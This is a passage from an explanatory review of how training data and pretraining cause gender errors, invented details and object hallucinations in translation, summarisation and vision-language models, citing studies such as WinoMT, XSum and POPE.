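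Four commercial systems, translating into up to eight languages, gave the right gender in 28.9 to 74.1 percent of sentences. All four did better in every language when the pronoun agreed with the stereotype. The gap ranged from 5.3 percentage points for SYSTRAN in Arabic to 47.3 for Amazon Translate in Hebrew. Two academic systems had the same weakness.

The researchers also put "pretty" before each woman's occupation and "handsome" before each man's. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1 to 63.5 percent in Spanish and from 37.7 to 48.9 percent in Russian. A human reader could already tell the person's gender from the pronoun, so the adjectives acted much as "hot" did before "spring", except that they made the correct translation more likely. In one sentence about a baker, the original Spanish translation used the masculine "el panadero" but referred to the same person as "ella" ("she").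 The system had translated the pronoun correctly but had not made the noun agree with it. When "pretty" was added, it wrote the feminine "la panadera".

The automatic labels matched those of human annotators 87 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent between the annotators themselves. Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove (2026) found in *Rethinking Gender Annotation for Bias Evaluation in Machine Translation* that the labelling program often fails to assign any gender to Italian translations. WinoMT counts these cases as errors, so raw accuracy on it may be somewhat too low. Labelling by a language model was about as reliable overall, but the model tended to assign a gender even to nouns whose form is the same for men and women.

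### Language models as translators

The errors persist in recent systems. In September 2025, ChatGPT translated a sentence into Italian using the masculine "il contadino" for a farmer who gave away apples "because she had too many of them".

A correct translation does not prove that a system used the pronoun, because the stereotype may have led to the same answer. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) therefore introduced minimal-pair accuracy, which credits a system only if it gets both the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence right. This also controls for other cues that stay the same within a pair. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) suggests that models may link a pronoun to the subject of the sentence or to the most recent noun.

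*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to three related language models translating from English into Italian. Llama2 is a general model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. TowerBase is Llama2 after further pretraining on multilingual text and translations, and TowerInstruct adds training on translation instructions. The researchers also replaced the pronouns with "they" to see which gender the models use when the sentence does not specify one.

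| Percentage of English-to-Italian translations | Llama2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gender, full set | 48.9 | 47.4 | 58.6 |
| Correct for men in stereotypically male occupations | 90.2 | 88.5 | 86.5 |
| Correct for men in stereotypically female occupations | 70.2 | 64.7 | 58.4 |
| Correct for women in stereotypically female occupations | 39.5 | 41.9 | 65.4 |
| Correct for women in stereotypically male occupations | 9.9 | 8.4 | 40.9 |
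| Correct for both "he" and "she" in a pair | 13.1 | 12.3 | 36.7 |
| Masculine when the pronoun is "they" | 85.3 | 85.6 | 75.2 |

The stereotype had a large effect on Llama2, which got women's gender right four times as often in stereotypically female occupations as in stereotypically male ones. But it still failed on most women in stereotypically female occupations, where the pronoun and the stereotype both point to a feminine form. A separate preference for masculine forms must account for many of those errors. The results for "they" show the same preference, and *ConGA* (2026) also found that TowerLLM (the Tower model family) and the older translator mBART overuse masculine forms, particularly when the English is neutral or ambiguous.

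Manna and colleagues call the preference measured with "they" a prior bias. It is not quite the language prior, since the model still has the occupation and the rest of the source. But it helps explain the low scores on pairs, because the model writes a feminine form only when the evidence from "she" is strong enough to overcome both the masculine default and, for many occupations, the stereotype.

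Instruction training roughly tripled accuracy on minimal pairs, but the additional pretraining that produced TowerBase did not improve it, even though two attention heads gave more weight to "she" in TowerBase than in Llama2. Attending more to the right word was evidently not enough to raise accuracy. The larger size and broader training of language models did not guarantee an advantage either, since mBART, an encoder-decoder translator, scored 38.5 percent on the pairs, slightly above TowerInstruct.

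Larger models can identify a person's gender from a sentence when asked directly. In *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B three worked examples and asked for the gender of a person in each sentence. It answered correctly 99.34 percent of the time. They then added this information to the prompts of five other language models, such as by writing "carpenter (female)". Translation quality usually improved slightly, and it fell when they supplied the wrong gender. This suggests that the difficulty lies partly in using the pronoun while translating rather than in understanding it. However, the model that identified the gender was not one of the five that translated, and the quality score measured the whole translation, not just gender.

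Translation systems also get gender wrong when they don't have to work out what a pronoun refers to. Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, tested translation from German, where the noun itself usually marks gender. Google Translate still turned "die Managerin", a female manager, into the masculine Spanish "el gerente". GPT-4o-mini was more accurate than five commercial translation systems in all seven target languages, with accuracy ranging from 55.4 percent in Russian to 95.8 percent in Spanish. Its stereotype gap, the difference in performance between sentences that match a gender stereotype and sentences that go against it, was at most 5.4 points in either direction except in Russian, where it did 15.5 points better on the second kind. Each set had only 121 sentences, so a five-point gap is about six sentences. Kappl also found that the original WinoMT code calculates this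 gap from accuracy, although Stanovsky and colleagues describe it as a difference in F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

When the source leaves a person's gender open, other words in the sentence can influence the gender chosen in translation. Hackenbuchner and colleagues used sentences without gendered pronouns, such as "The clever assistant finished the work". For occupations held mostly by women, adding "pleasant" or "shy" made a masculine translation less likely. For the other occupations, 87 to 93 percent of the translations into Greek, German and Spanish were masculine whatever the adjective. In *GENDER1PERSON*, Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski (2025) found that the gender given to the writer of a translated product review depended largely on the product, even in systems that looked balanced overall. These choices are consistent with the source, but they add a gender it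 does not specify, based on a correlation.

### Why removing the source would not reveal the error

A blank source is a useful test for the language prior, but it would not reproduce the mistake about John's wife, because nothing in "John traf seine Frau" would lead the decoder to write about a spring of either kind. The influence must have come from the English word "hot". "Quelle" is feminine and takes "in der", while "Frühling" is masculine and would need "im". Google Translate wrote "in der" before "heißen", so it had ruled out "Frühling" before the German sentence contained any word for "hot". Leaving "hot" out of the English sentence did restore the season.

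PMI would not expose the error either. The English sentence makes "Quelle" far more probable, so the PMI between the two is high, as it would be for a correct translation. Once "heißen" is in the output, the language prior also favours "Quelle", but by then the source has already misled the system.

When testing gender, a blank source would remove both the pronoun and the occupation that carries the stereotype. The general preference for masculine forms might well remain, since a decoder can learn it from Italian text alone. Changing one word at a time can separate the effect of the pronoun from that of the occupation. Replacing "she" with "he" shows whether the pronoun has any effect, and changing the occupation while keeping "she" shows how strongly the stereotype competes with the pronoun.

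## Where the associations come from: training pairs, fine-tuning and pretraining

Emelin and colleagues could link their translation models' errors to co-occurrence counts because the models were trained only on one collection of sentence pairs. A summariser such as BART could acquire an association in either pretraining or fine-tuning. To find out which, researchers change one stage while keeping the other fixed, or compare the model's predictions before and after fine-tuning. The source matters because cleaner fine-tuning data may not remove an association learned in pretraining.

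### References that say more than the source

Some associations come from references that contain things their sources do not. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, give an example from WikiBio, which pairs Wikipedia information boxes with opening sentences. The box for Michael Dahlquist lists his dates, birthplace (Seattle) and occupation (drummer). The reference calls him "a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm", but the box does not mention Silkworm, so no system could work out the name from it.

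The same paper reports that 62 percent of WikiBio references add information. Three crowd workers judged each pair, and a majority vote decided whether the reference contained only what a reader could infer from the box. The workers agreed only moderately because they had different ideas of a reasonable inference. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) notes the same problem in ToTTo, which has about 121,000 training examples. Its builders used a simple similarity rule to match each Wikipedia table with a sentence from the same page, and such a sentence can easily contain information that the table lacks.

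Training on such pairs rewards a model for inventing details. Suppose that 60 percent of the references for drummers go on to name a band and that the boxes never do. After "was a drummer", a model minimizes its average loss by giving "in" a probability of 0.6, the rate at which the references continue that way. Its average loss on that word is then 0.67, compared with 2.77 for a model that gives "in" only 0.01 and otherwise ends the sentence. Greedy decoding from the first model writes "in" every time, and after "in the" the model has to name a band. Its best guess is the band that most often follows similar boxes in the training data.

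A model with the lowest possible loss would have written the correct city in the example of the singer from Oslo, but here such a model invents a band. Further training on the same pairs only makes it better at imitating the references. Its guess will usually be wrong, since Dhingra and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that a system would produce "Silkworm" without seeing it in the table.

Automatic scores can encourage the same behaviour, because the standard ones, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that an output shares with the reference. Dhingra and colleagues demonstrated this with several made-up descriptions of Dahlquist. One that put him in "the California band Grateful Dead" received a BLEU score of 0.79, while one that correctly called him a drummer from Seattle, Washington, received 0.73. They also asked people to compare the output of 13 versions of their best system.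 ROUGE had a correlation of −0.59 with people's preferences across these versions, so a developer who chose a version by its ROUGE score would tend to pick a worse one.

However, a system can be more faithful than its references. The judges, who were told to penalize any added information even if it was true, preferred the best system's sentences to the human-written references. That system could copy words directly from the table.

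Sports reports show the problem in longer texts. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) pairs basketball statistics with professional reports from one website and fan-written reports from another. The fans often wrote about things other than the statistics. Systems trained on their reports reached a BLEU score of at most 1.78 out of 100, so the researchers concentrated on the professional reports, where the best score was about 14.5. They attribute the failure to the references, although the fans' reports were also much more informal and more than twice as long.

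Wiseman and colleagues used a program to extract statements from the reports, such as a player's number of points, and compare them with the statistics. By this measure, 92 percent of the statements in the professional reports were correct, compared with 47 to 71 percent for the neural systems. A fixed template with blanks for the names and numbers scored 99 percent. *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) reports that the researchers later corrected a bug in how they had built the dataset, so these percentages are approximate.

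One generated report began with the Houston Rockets losing 117–91 in Salt Lake City, but a few sentences later described them securing victory "in front of their home crowd". Nothing in the statistics supported the phrase, so Wiseman and colleagues suggest that the language model simply assigned it a high probability. Home crowds and victories probably often appear together in basketball reports, as late leads and victories do in football reports.

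Maynez and colleagues annotated XSum and found added material in 73.1 percent of the journalists' references and in 63.3 to 71.5 percent of the summaries by four systems that had learned from such references. The journalists presumably knew that their additions were true, but most of the systems' additions were false. The training pairs reward a summariser for including background details without giving it a reliable way to find them.

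One article in the collection reports that Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The reference adds that the election was in 2016, and one system correctly added the year too. Another system called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The article mentions UKIP supporters, and Nigel Farage led the party at the time, so the first name probably came from a learned association with the party.

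Copying words from the source does not fully solve the problem. Of the four summarisers, the one with a copying mechanism added material least often but misrepresented the article most often. The only one pretrained on general text was the most faithful, but only 34.7 percent of its summaries were either faithful to the article or true.

### Adding mismatched pairs on purpose

These comparisons do not prove that the references caused the errors, because the researchers did not train the same systems on faithful references. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) tested the effect of mismatched training pairs directly in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. They started with 160,000 German and English sentence pairs and added 21,000 pairs of unrelated sentences, which made up about 12 percent of the resulting data. They arranged the added pairs in four ways,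 trained a separate translation model on each version, and checked the translations of 21 sentences by hand.

| Added pairs | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different target | 7 of 21 translations unrelated to the source | 3 of 21 unrelated |
| 21,000 different sources sharing 21 targets | 9 of 21 unrelated, including 8 exact copies of a training target | 2 of 21 unrelated, both exact copies |
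| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different targets | 16 of 21 translations repeat phrases in a loop | 10 of 21 loop |
| 21 mismatched pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | The wrong targets, word for word | The wrong targets, word for word |
| None | No hallucinations | No hallucinations |

When thousands of different sources share a target, the decoder learns that the target can follow almost any source, which gives it a strong prior for that complete sentence. Each of the 21 shared sentences made up about 0.55 percent of all training targets, 1,000 times the share of a sentence that occurs once. One German test sentence describes an unpleasant situation that "we" want to avoid in future. The model trained on shared targets translated it as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this".

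A source with 1,000 different targets causes the opposite problem, since nothing in it predicts which target will follow. The best the model can do is spread its probability over all of them, which favours common phrases. That may be why these translators looped. For the same German sentence, one produced a string of phrases about "the us" and "the past two decades" that ended "but the world has been in the past".

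A standard test would have revealed little of this. On ordinary German test sentences, the translator without added pairs scored 33.7 BLEU, and the other four scored between 33.3 and 34.0. The experiment used a small training set, deliberately extreme patterns and only 21 sentences, so its percentages are not estimates of how often a commercial translator fails. But because the researchers chose the 21,000 pairs themselves and kept the rest of the data the same, the experiment is much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

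Errors from mismatched pairs can also multiply when developers train one model on the output of another. In knowledge distillation, a new model learns from an existing model's translations instead of human ones. An automatic detector flagged 41 likely hallucinations in the original human data, 120 when a translator trained without the added pairs retranslated it, and 688 when the translator trained on shared targets did. Developers also use back-translation, in which a model translates ordinary text to create extra training pairs. Given a million English sentences, the translator trained on shared targets produced 7,280 likely hallucinations. The detector missed most looping translations, and Raunak and colleagues did not train new models on the contaminated data.

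A correct training pair can still lead to hallucinations if the model memorises it. In one study, researchers estimated how strongly a model had memorised each pair by comparing translation models that had seen the pair in training with others that had not. They then added a common word to the start of the source sentence. At least one such word caused a hallucination for 51 of the 100 most strongly memorised sentences, compared with one of 100 others. The gap depended on how they measured memorisation, and shrank to eight against four with their crudest measure. A memorised sentence seems to work as a single unit, so a small change to the source leaves the model without a usable translation.

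### What fine-tuning supplies

Fine-tuning can give a model facts as well as unwanted tendencies. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) examined 2,838 entities, such as names, places, dates and numbers, in 800 BART-generated summaries of XSum articles. The source articles supported about 68 percent of the entities. Another 15.5 percent were unsupported but true, and 14.8 percent were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify. The remaining 1.9 percent misused something in the source article.

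About 30 percent of the entities came from outside the source, and half of those were correct. In one case, the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary introduced him as "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Maynez and colleagues had earlier found that over 90 percent of added material was false, but they used a stricter test and weaker models than BART. Their three annotators judged whole summaries, so one false detail was enough to make a summary false, and a summary counted as true only if all three agreed.

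To find out where BART had learned the true additions, Cao and colleagues trained two more models from the same pretrained BART to fill in a masked entity in a summary, given the article. They trained one on XSum and the other on CNN/DailyMail, another collection of news articles with summaries. Because the two models had the same pretraining, differences between their predictions had to come from fine-tuning. The models gave similar probabilities to entities that the article supported, but many of the true additions had a high probability under the XSum model and a very low one under the CNN/DailyMail model.

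The simplest explanation is that BART learned these facts from XSum. Alternatively, it may have known them already, and the model trained on XSum may have learned to add background information while the model trained on the other collection learned to keep to the article. Cao and colleagues therefore searched both collections for the ten training examples most similar to each article and counted how often the added entity appeared in them. Entities to which the XSum model assigned at least about 150 times the probability that the other model did appeared an average of 2.19 times in the XSum examples and 0.77 times in the others. For entities to which the XSum model did not assign a higher probability, the averages were much closer, at 2.85 and 2.46. This makes XSum a likely source of many of the facts, though it does not rule out that the model also learned a habit of adding them.

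Invented author names are a clearer case. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, gave the same newswire articles to two versions of BART, one fine-tuned on XSum and the other on CNN/DailyMail. Both sometimes credited an article to a writer it did not mention. The XSum version named BBC contributors, most often Farai Sevenzo (352 times), while the CNN/DailyMail version named CNN contributors such as Bob Greene and David Frum. The pretrained model and the articles were the same, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning data.

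Many of the XSum version's false credits began with a phrase about a "series of letters" from journalists. Xu and Durrett had found a similar stock opening among the words that the fine-tuned summariser could predict without its article but the pretrained model could not. They also counted how often such phrases occur in training summaries. In XSum, "from" follows "letters" 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.6 percent in CNN/DailyMail. Across all the word pairs in that group, the second word follows the first 16.2 percent of the time in XSum and 6.0 percent in CNN/DailyMail. Once a summary has begun with the stock phrase, the prior makes a writer's name likely, whether or not the article contains one.

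The clearest examples of words that only the pretrained model could predict without the article come from CNN/DailyMail. One summary begins "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie", and the pretrained model gave "Jenner" a probability of 0.99 as the next word. After fine-tuning, the model without the article gave an equally high probability to "Min", presumably the start of "Minogue". The article names Jenner, so the finished summary was correct. But there is more than one famous Kylie, and a probability of 0.99 from so little text suggests that the sentence was in the pretraining data.

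Xu and Durrett tested this idea by searching OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages of the kind used in pretraining. They found 512 of the 11,490 CNN/DailyMail test examples in it, or about 4.5 percent, usually including large parts of the reference summary. They could not check exactly what BART had seen, so the overlap makes memorisation plausible but does not prove it in any particular case. It also means that a correct summary may come partly from the model's memory as well as from the article.

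### Names, nationalities and pretraining

*When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) traces one association from a pretrained model into its summaries. Its first example is an article that describes "Jung Lee" as a well-known French writer born in Paris. BART, after fine-tuning on XSum, called Lee "one of South Korea's best-known writers". The article also mentions an interest in Confucian culture, which could have contributed to the error, so this example alone does not show that the name caused it.

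In the main experiment, the researchers collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people from 15 countries. Each paragraph states the person's nationality. To isolate the effect of the name, they replaced it with that of someone from another country and left the rest of the paragraph unchanged. They summarised 400 altered biographies for every pair of countries and counted a summary as an error if it gave the nationality usually associated with the new name instead of the one in the text.

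In a biography of Antoine Richard, a former French athlete and five-time national 100-metre champion, the name was changed to Naoki Tsukahara. BART's summary stated that Tsukahara "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The biography mentions neither his parents nor his birthplace. The invented family would explain both the nationality suggested by the new name and the one given in the biography.

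The table below gives error rates by the region the inserted name came from. The last column shows the average length of the passages each system copied from the article. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original network unchanged.

| XSum summariser | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa | Copied passage, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all parameters fine-tuned | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% | 2.0 |
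| BART, adapter only | 2.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 1.4% | 1.7 |
| BART, last decoder layer only | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 4.7 |
| PEGASUS | 0.6% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 8.5 |

The fully fine-tuned BART made errors almost ten times as often with Asian names as with names from the Americas. PEGASUS, another pretrained summariser, made far fewer errors, probably because it copied much longer passages. A system that copies a phrase such as "a former athlete from France" doesn't have to generate the nationality itself.

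The effect of a name also depended on the rest of the biography. A European name caused an error in 21 percent of cases when it replaced an Asian or African name, but in only 6 percent when it replaced an American or another European one. In translation, the effect of "hot" on "spring" likewise depended on the surrounding words.

BART might have memorized facts about these particular people, since its pretraining text probably included Wikipedia. Ladhak and colleagues consider this unlikely, because all the original names came from Wikipedia but mainly the Asian ones caused errors. They also inserted names from a different list, and the error rates were 26 percent for Chinese names and 32 percent for Vietnamese names, compared with 4 percent for German names and 2 percent for French names.

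To measure the association before fine-tuning, the researchers gave the pretrained models sentences of the form "[Name] is a citizen of" and checked which country they assigned the highest probability. BART ranked the right country first for 71.2 percent of the Asian names, 54.5 percent of the European, 35.3 percent of the African and 14.3 percent of those from the Americas. PEGASUS was less accurate overall, at 44.0 percent for Asian names and below 20 percent for the other regions. Across the 15 countries, these scores correlated strongly with the error rates in the summaries, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for PEGASUS. For BART, the paper reports 0.83 in its text and 0.80 in its figure.

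The match is not exact, since BART guessed the nationality of African names more than twice as often as that of names from the Americas, yet the error rates for the two were similar. The correlation also does not establish that pretraining caused the errors, because the researchers did not change the pretraining. The nationality of some names may be easier to identify, which would both improve the guesses and raise the error rate. Ladhak and colleagues suggest that Korean or Vietnamese names are easier to link to a single country than Swahili names, which are common in both Kenya and Tanzania. They also suggest that pretraining text may describe Asian people in stereotyped ways, or that certain spellings may be easier for a model to recognise.

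Changing the fine-tuning provides further evidence. XSum's references often include information that isn't in the article, so the researchers also fine-tuned BART on two cleaner datasets, CNN/DailyMail and New York Times articles. The errors became much rarer, but their correlation with the pretrained model's guesses was even higher, at 0.91 and 0.94. Using adapters also cut the overall error rate, from 12.9 to 6.7 percent, and only slightly reduced overlap with the reference summaries. Training only the last layer cut it to 4.6 percent, but the summaries copied more from the article and overlapped less with the references.

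Ladhak and colleagues conclude that these choices changed the number of errors but not their distribution across nationalities, although the proportions did shift somewhat. With an adapter, Asian names caused about 6 times as many errors as names from the Americas. When only the last layer was trained, they caused about 16 times as many. Asian names were the worst affected in every version, followed by European names in all the BART versions. We would expect this if pretraining created the association and fine-tuning affected how often it reached the summary. *AdvSumm* (2025), which tests adversarial training as a remedy, reports significantly lower error rates for Asian nationalities than with ordinary BART.

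### Newer summarisers

Researchers studying later summarisers have mostly looked at other associations. Steen and Markert tested three sizes of Llama 2 chat, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, alongside BART and PEGASUS. They took 683 newswire articles and made 20 versions of each, changing first names, titles and pronouns so that people appeared as men or women. They found no sign that gender affected whether any of the models mentioned a person. Their measures did detect the difference when they explicitly asked the 13-billion-parameter model to focus on women, so the result was not due to an insensitive test.

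The people the models invented were mostly men. The largest Llama model added 259 men and 26 women across its 13,660 summaries. Most of these additions were real names that the researchers had changed in the articles, or first names that the articles had left out. Mikhail Gorbachev was added most often. A surname and the surrounding events were apparently enough for the model to produce the full name, even when the article gave a different first name. Steen and Markert attribute the imbalance to the male-dominated news of the period in which the articles appeared. Unlike the specially trained summarisers, Llama 2 did not invent BBC or CNN authors.

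Unlike the other models, BART fine-tuned on XSum also sometimes described a woman appointed to a senior post as the "first woman" or "first female" to hold it. It did this 23 times without support in the article, but wrote "first man" only once and never wrote "first male". The experiment does not establish whether BART learned the pattern from news summaries or from pretraining.

*NameBERT* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model since superseded, on 1,041 factual questions whose answers were people's names. The model had to answer from memory, without a source document, and got 33.6 percent right. Its wrong answers largely matched the correct ones in likely national origin, so it did not generally replace, for example, Japanese names with English ones. Its accuracy still varied considerably between origins and was not highest for English names.

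*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) did find a skew when three language models had to name academic papers' authors. English and other Western names were 1.5 to 1.6 times as common among the invented authors as in a dataset of 1.9 million papers. Korean names were 1.4 to 1.8 times as common and Japanese names 1.4 to 1.6 times, while the share of Chinese names was close to the real one in the paper's example. The results may differ from those for GPT-4o because the two studies used different questions and baselines. The baseline for GPT-4o was the correct answers to a quiz, while the baseline here was the names in the dataset.

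## When the source is an image: captions and visual questions

When the source and output are both text, their effects on the next word are hard to separate. Replacing a name in a biography changes the source, but the new name usually also appears in the summary, where it can influence the words that follow. When the source is an image, researchers can blank it out or replace it without changing the question or the answer so far.

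Most of the systems discussed here are vision-language models. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, and a language model uses these and the question to write its answer. The language model has usually learned from large amounts of text before it receives any images, so it begins with a strong language prior.

### Answering without the picture

Early systems for visual question answering, the task of answering a question about a photograph, could score well without using the photograph. In the first version of the VQA dataset, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), "tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39 percent of those beginning "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scored 87 percent. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question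 Answering* (2019) explains that this happens because people ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture only when there is one.

*Yin and Yang* (2015) measured the language prior in visual questions with a simple program that stored the most common answer for each question opening of up to four words. To remove the advantage of guessing this way, workers edited clip-art scenes so that the answer to a question changed from "yes" to "no" or the reverse.

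Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, did the same for photographs, pairing each image with a similar one for which the same question had a different answer. A model that ignores the picture gives both images the same answer, so it can get at most one right. All the models they tested did significantly worse on the balanced dataset, known as VQA v2.0.

Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, instead redivided the existing questions between training and test. They grouped questions with the same opening and the same answer, and put each group entirely in one set. "Tennis" became the most common answer to "What sport" questions in training and "skiing" the most common in the test, so a learned answer that was merely unhelpful on the balanced pairs is wrong here. Again, every existing model they tested did significantly worse. The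 models had evidently relied on the question, although neither result means that they ignored the picture altogether.

### Objects that are not there

Captions give the prior more opportunities, because each word also depends on the words before it. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR, which counts the objects that a caption names but the picture does not contain. It has two versions:

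CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

Suppose a one-sentence caption mentions a man, a table, a laptop and a cup, but the picture has no cup. CHAIRᵢ is then 1/4 and CHAIRₛ is 1. CHAIR's list of the objects in the picture combines human-made labels with the objects named in the reference captions. It finds objects in the new caption by matching words, so it can wrongly count the colour "orange" as the fruit. It also doesn't penalise omissions, so a system can improve its score by mentioning fewer objects.

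Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, replaced the caption with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test, POPE, has six questions about each of 500 images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from objects that are common in the dataset (the "popular" version), or from objects that often occur with those in the picture (the "adversarial" version). A model that has learned these co-occurrences should answer "yes" to absent objects most often in the adversarial version.

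*NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the precision and recall on POPE of the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. From these we can calculate that the share of absent objects to which the model said "yes" rose from 6 percent in the random version to 9 percent in the popular version and 15 percent in the adversarial version. The model also said "no" to about 27 percent of the objects that were present, so most of its errors were objects it missed.

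### Failing to see or failing to use

A model might name an absent object because it misperceived the picture or because its language prior outweighed what it perceived. To separate these causes in captions, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the photograph with a blank grey image and kept the caption in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. They classed an error as language-based if the model still predicted the same hallucinated object at the same place, and as image-sensitive otherwise, though the prior may have contributed to some of the image-sensitive errors too.

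Hallucinated objects are more common towards the end of a caption. One explanation is that the objects already mentioned make the model more likely to mention others. In an example from Ren and colleagues, LLaVA described a photograph of a taxi and added a suitcase and a truck. Another is that captions usually describe large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognise, last. When Chen and colleagues asked the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 to describe the least obvious objects first, hallucinations appeared much earlier. The difficulty of recognising these objects therefore probably explains part of the pattern.

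Ren and colleagues attribute more of the error to the language model. They took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly on the random version of POPE and tested its vision encoder alone on the same images. The encoder comes from CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with text, so it can compare an image with a phrase such as "A photo of a dog". It correctly identified whether the object was present in 83 percent of these cases. They conclude that the encoder detects the objects and that the hallucinations come mainly from the language model's prior.

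However, their other figures weaken this conclusion. The encoder's precision of 83.7 percent and recall of 98.3 percent together imply that the object was present in about 82 percent of these cases. In those, LLaVA wrongly denied that the object was there. A detector that always answered "yes" would also have scored about 82 percent. When the object was absent, the encoder rejected it only about 15 percent of the time. The test is therefore weak evidence about invented objects and not much stronger about missed ones.

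The same researchers compared LLaVA's predictions with those its language model made from the question alone. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. It averaged 1.20 when LLaVA was right and 0.46 when it was wrong, so the wrong answers were closer to what the text alone suggested. A strong language prior would produce this pattern, but so would an image the encoder could not interpret, because the model would then have to rely mostly on the text. In a clearer example, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave the number of dwarfs in a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs as "seven", whether or not it received the picture. As a remedy, Ren and colleagues propose subtracting the text-only prediction, much as visual contrastive decoding subtracts one made from a distorted image.

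### Ruling out the expected word

Sometimes the picture contains both the right answer and the expected one. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, give the example of a caption with a missing word, "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The text suggests volleyball, but in the photograph the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball.

The researchers measured the prior by removing the picture and comparing the model's favourite word with the correct one:

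prior score = p(favourite word | text) / [p(favourite word | text) + p(correct word | text)]

If the text alone gave volleyball a probability of 0.60 and soccer 0.05, the score would be 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92. This is equivalent to prior odds of 12 to 1, which the evidence from the picture has to overcome. A score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1.

Fang and colleagues then divided the task into four stages. The first three are yes-or-no questions about the picture, and the fourth is filling in the blank. They compared two groups of captions that the model had completed wrongly from the text alone. After receiving the picture, the model kept its wrong word in the biased cases and corrected it in the unbiased cases. The table shows the range of results for four models.

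| Stage and example questions | Right answer | Correct in biased cases | Correct in unbiased cases | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is soccer being played in the image? | Yes | 64.1–92.9% | 78.2–98.7% | 9.8 |
| 2. Are the women playing soccer? Are the men playing volleyball? | Yes | 74.4–88.6% | 89.4–97.5% | 10.7 |
| 3. Are the women playing volleyball? Are the men playing soccer? | No | 16.1–29.7% | 52.7–61.1% | 33.7 |

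Even in the biased cases, the models usually agreed that the women were playing soccer, but they also usually agreed that they were playing volleyball. Fang and colleagues conclude that recognising the right object and its relation to the women is not enough, because the model must also reject the misleading alternative.

The format of the questions complicates this interpretation. The right answer is always "yes" in the first two stages and always "no" in the third, so a model biased toward answering "yes" would do well on the first two and badly on the third regardless of the image. The gaps in the first two stages may also be small because most scores are close to 100 percent. And "Are the women playing volleyball?" is nearly the same question as the blank in the caption, so a model that fills in "volleyball" would probably answer the question wrong too.

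The prior can also affect the last step. Fang and colleagues took the captions for which a model had answered all the questions correctly and split them by prior score. Five models filled in the blank correctly in 92.6 to 98.3 percent of cases when the score was below 0.99, and in 89.9 to 95.6 percent when it was 0.99 or above. Accuracy fell in every model, by 1.8 to 7.8 points, though some groups were small. Models therefore do sometimes fail to use evidence they have perceived correctly, but this was uncommon once they had also ruled out the alternative.

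Rewording the caption could change the answer for the same picture. A Qwen model completed "A man holding a __ at the dinner table" with "corn", but correctly answered "baby" when the caption was "At the dinner table, a man is holding a __". The prior score for "corn" fell from 0.996 to 0.885 with the new wording. The researchers picked such pairs to show that this can happen, so the examples don't show how often it does. They also acknowledge that something about the new wording other than the lower prior score might have changed the answer.

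### Why more attention to the picture may not help

Fang and colleagues argue that a model that neglects the picture cannot be fixed just by making it attend more to the picture. Volleyball is in the beach photograph too, so extra attention could strengthen the wrong answer as easily as the right one. They did not vary attention themselves, but they cite experiments by others in which doing so reduced hallucinations and some in which the bias remained.

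Measurements of attention during captioning support their caution. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) analysed LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 5,000 photographs. On average, the model gave the image more attention when it named a real object than when it invented one. But among objects at the same position in the caption, the difference usually disappeared or reversed.

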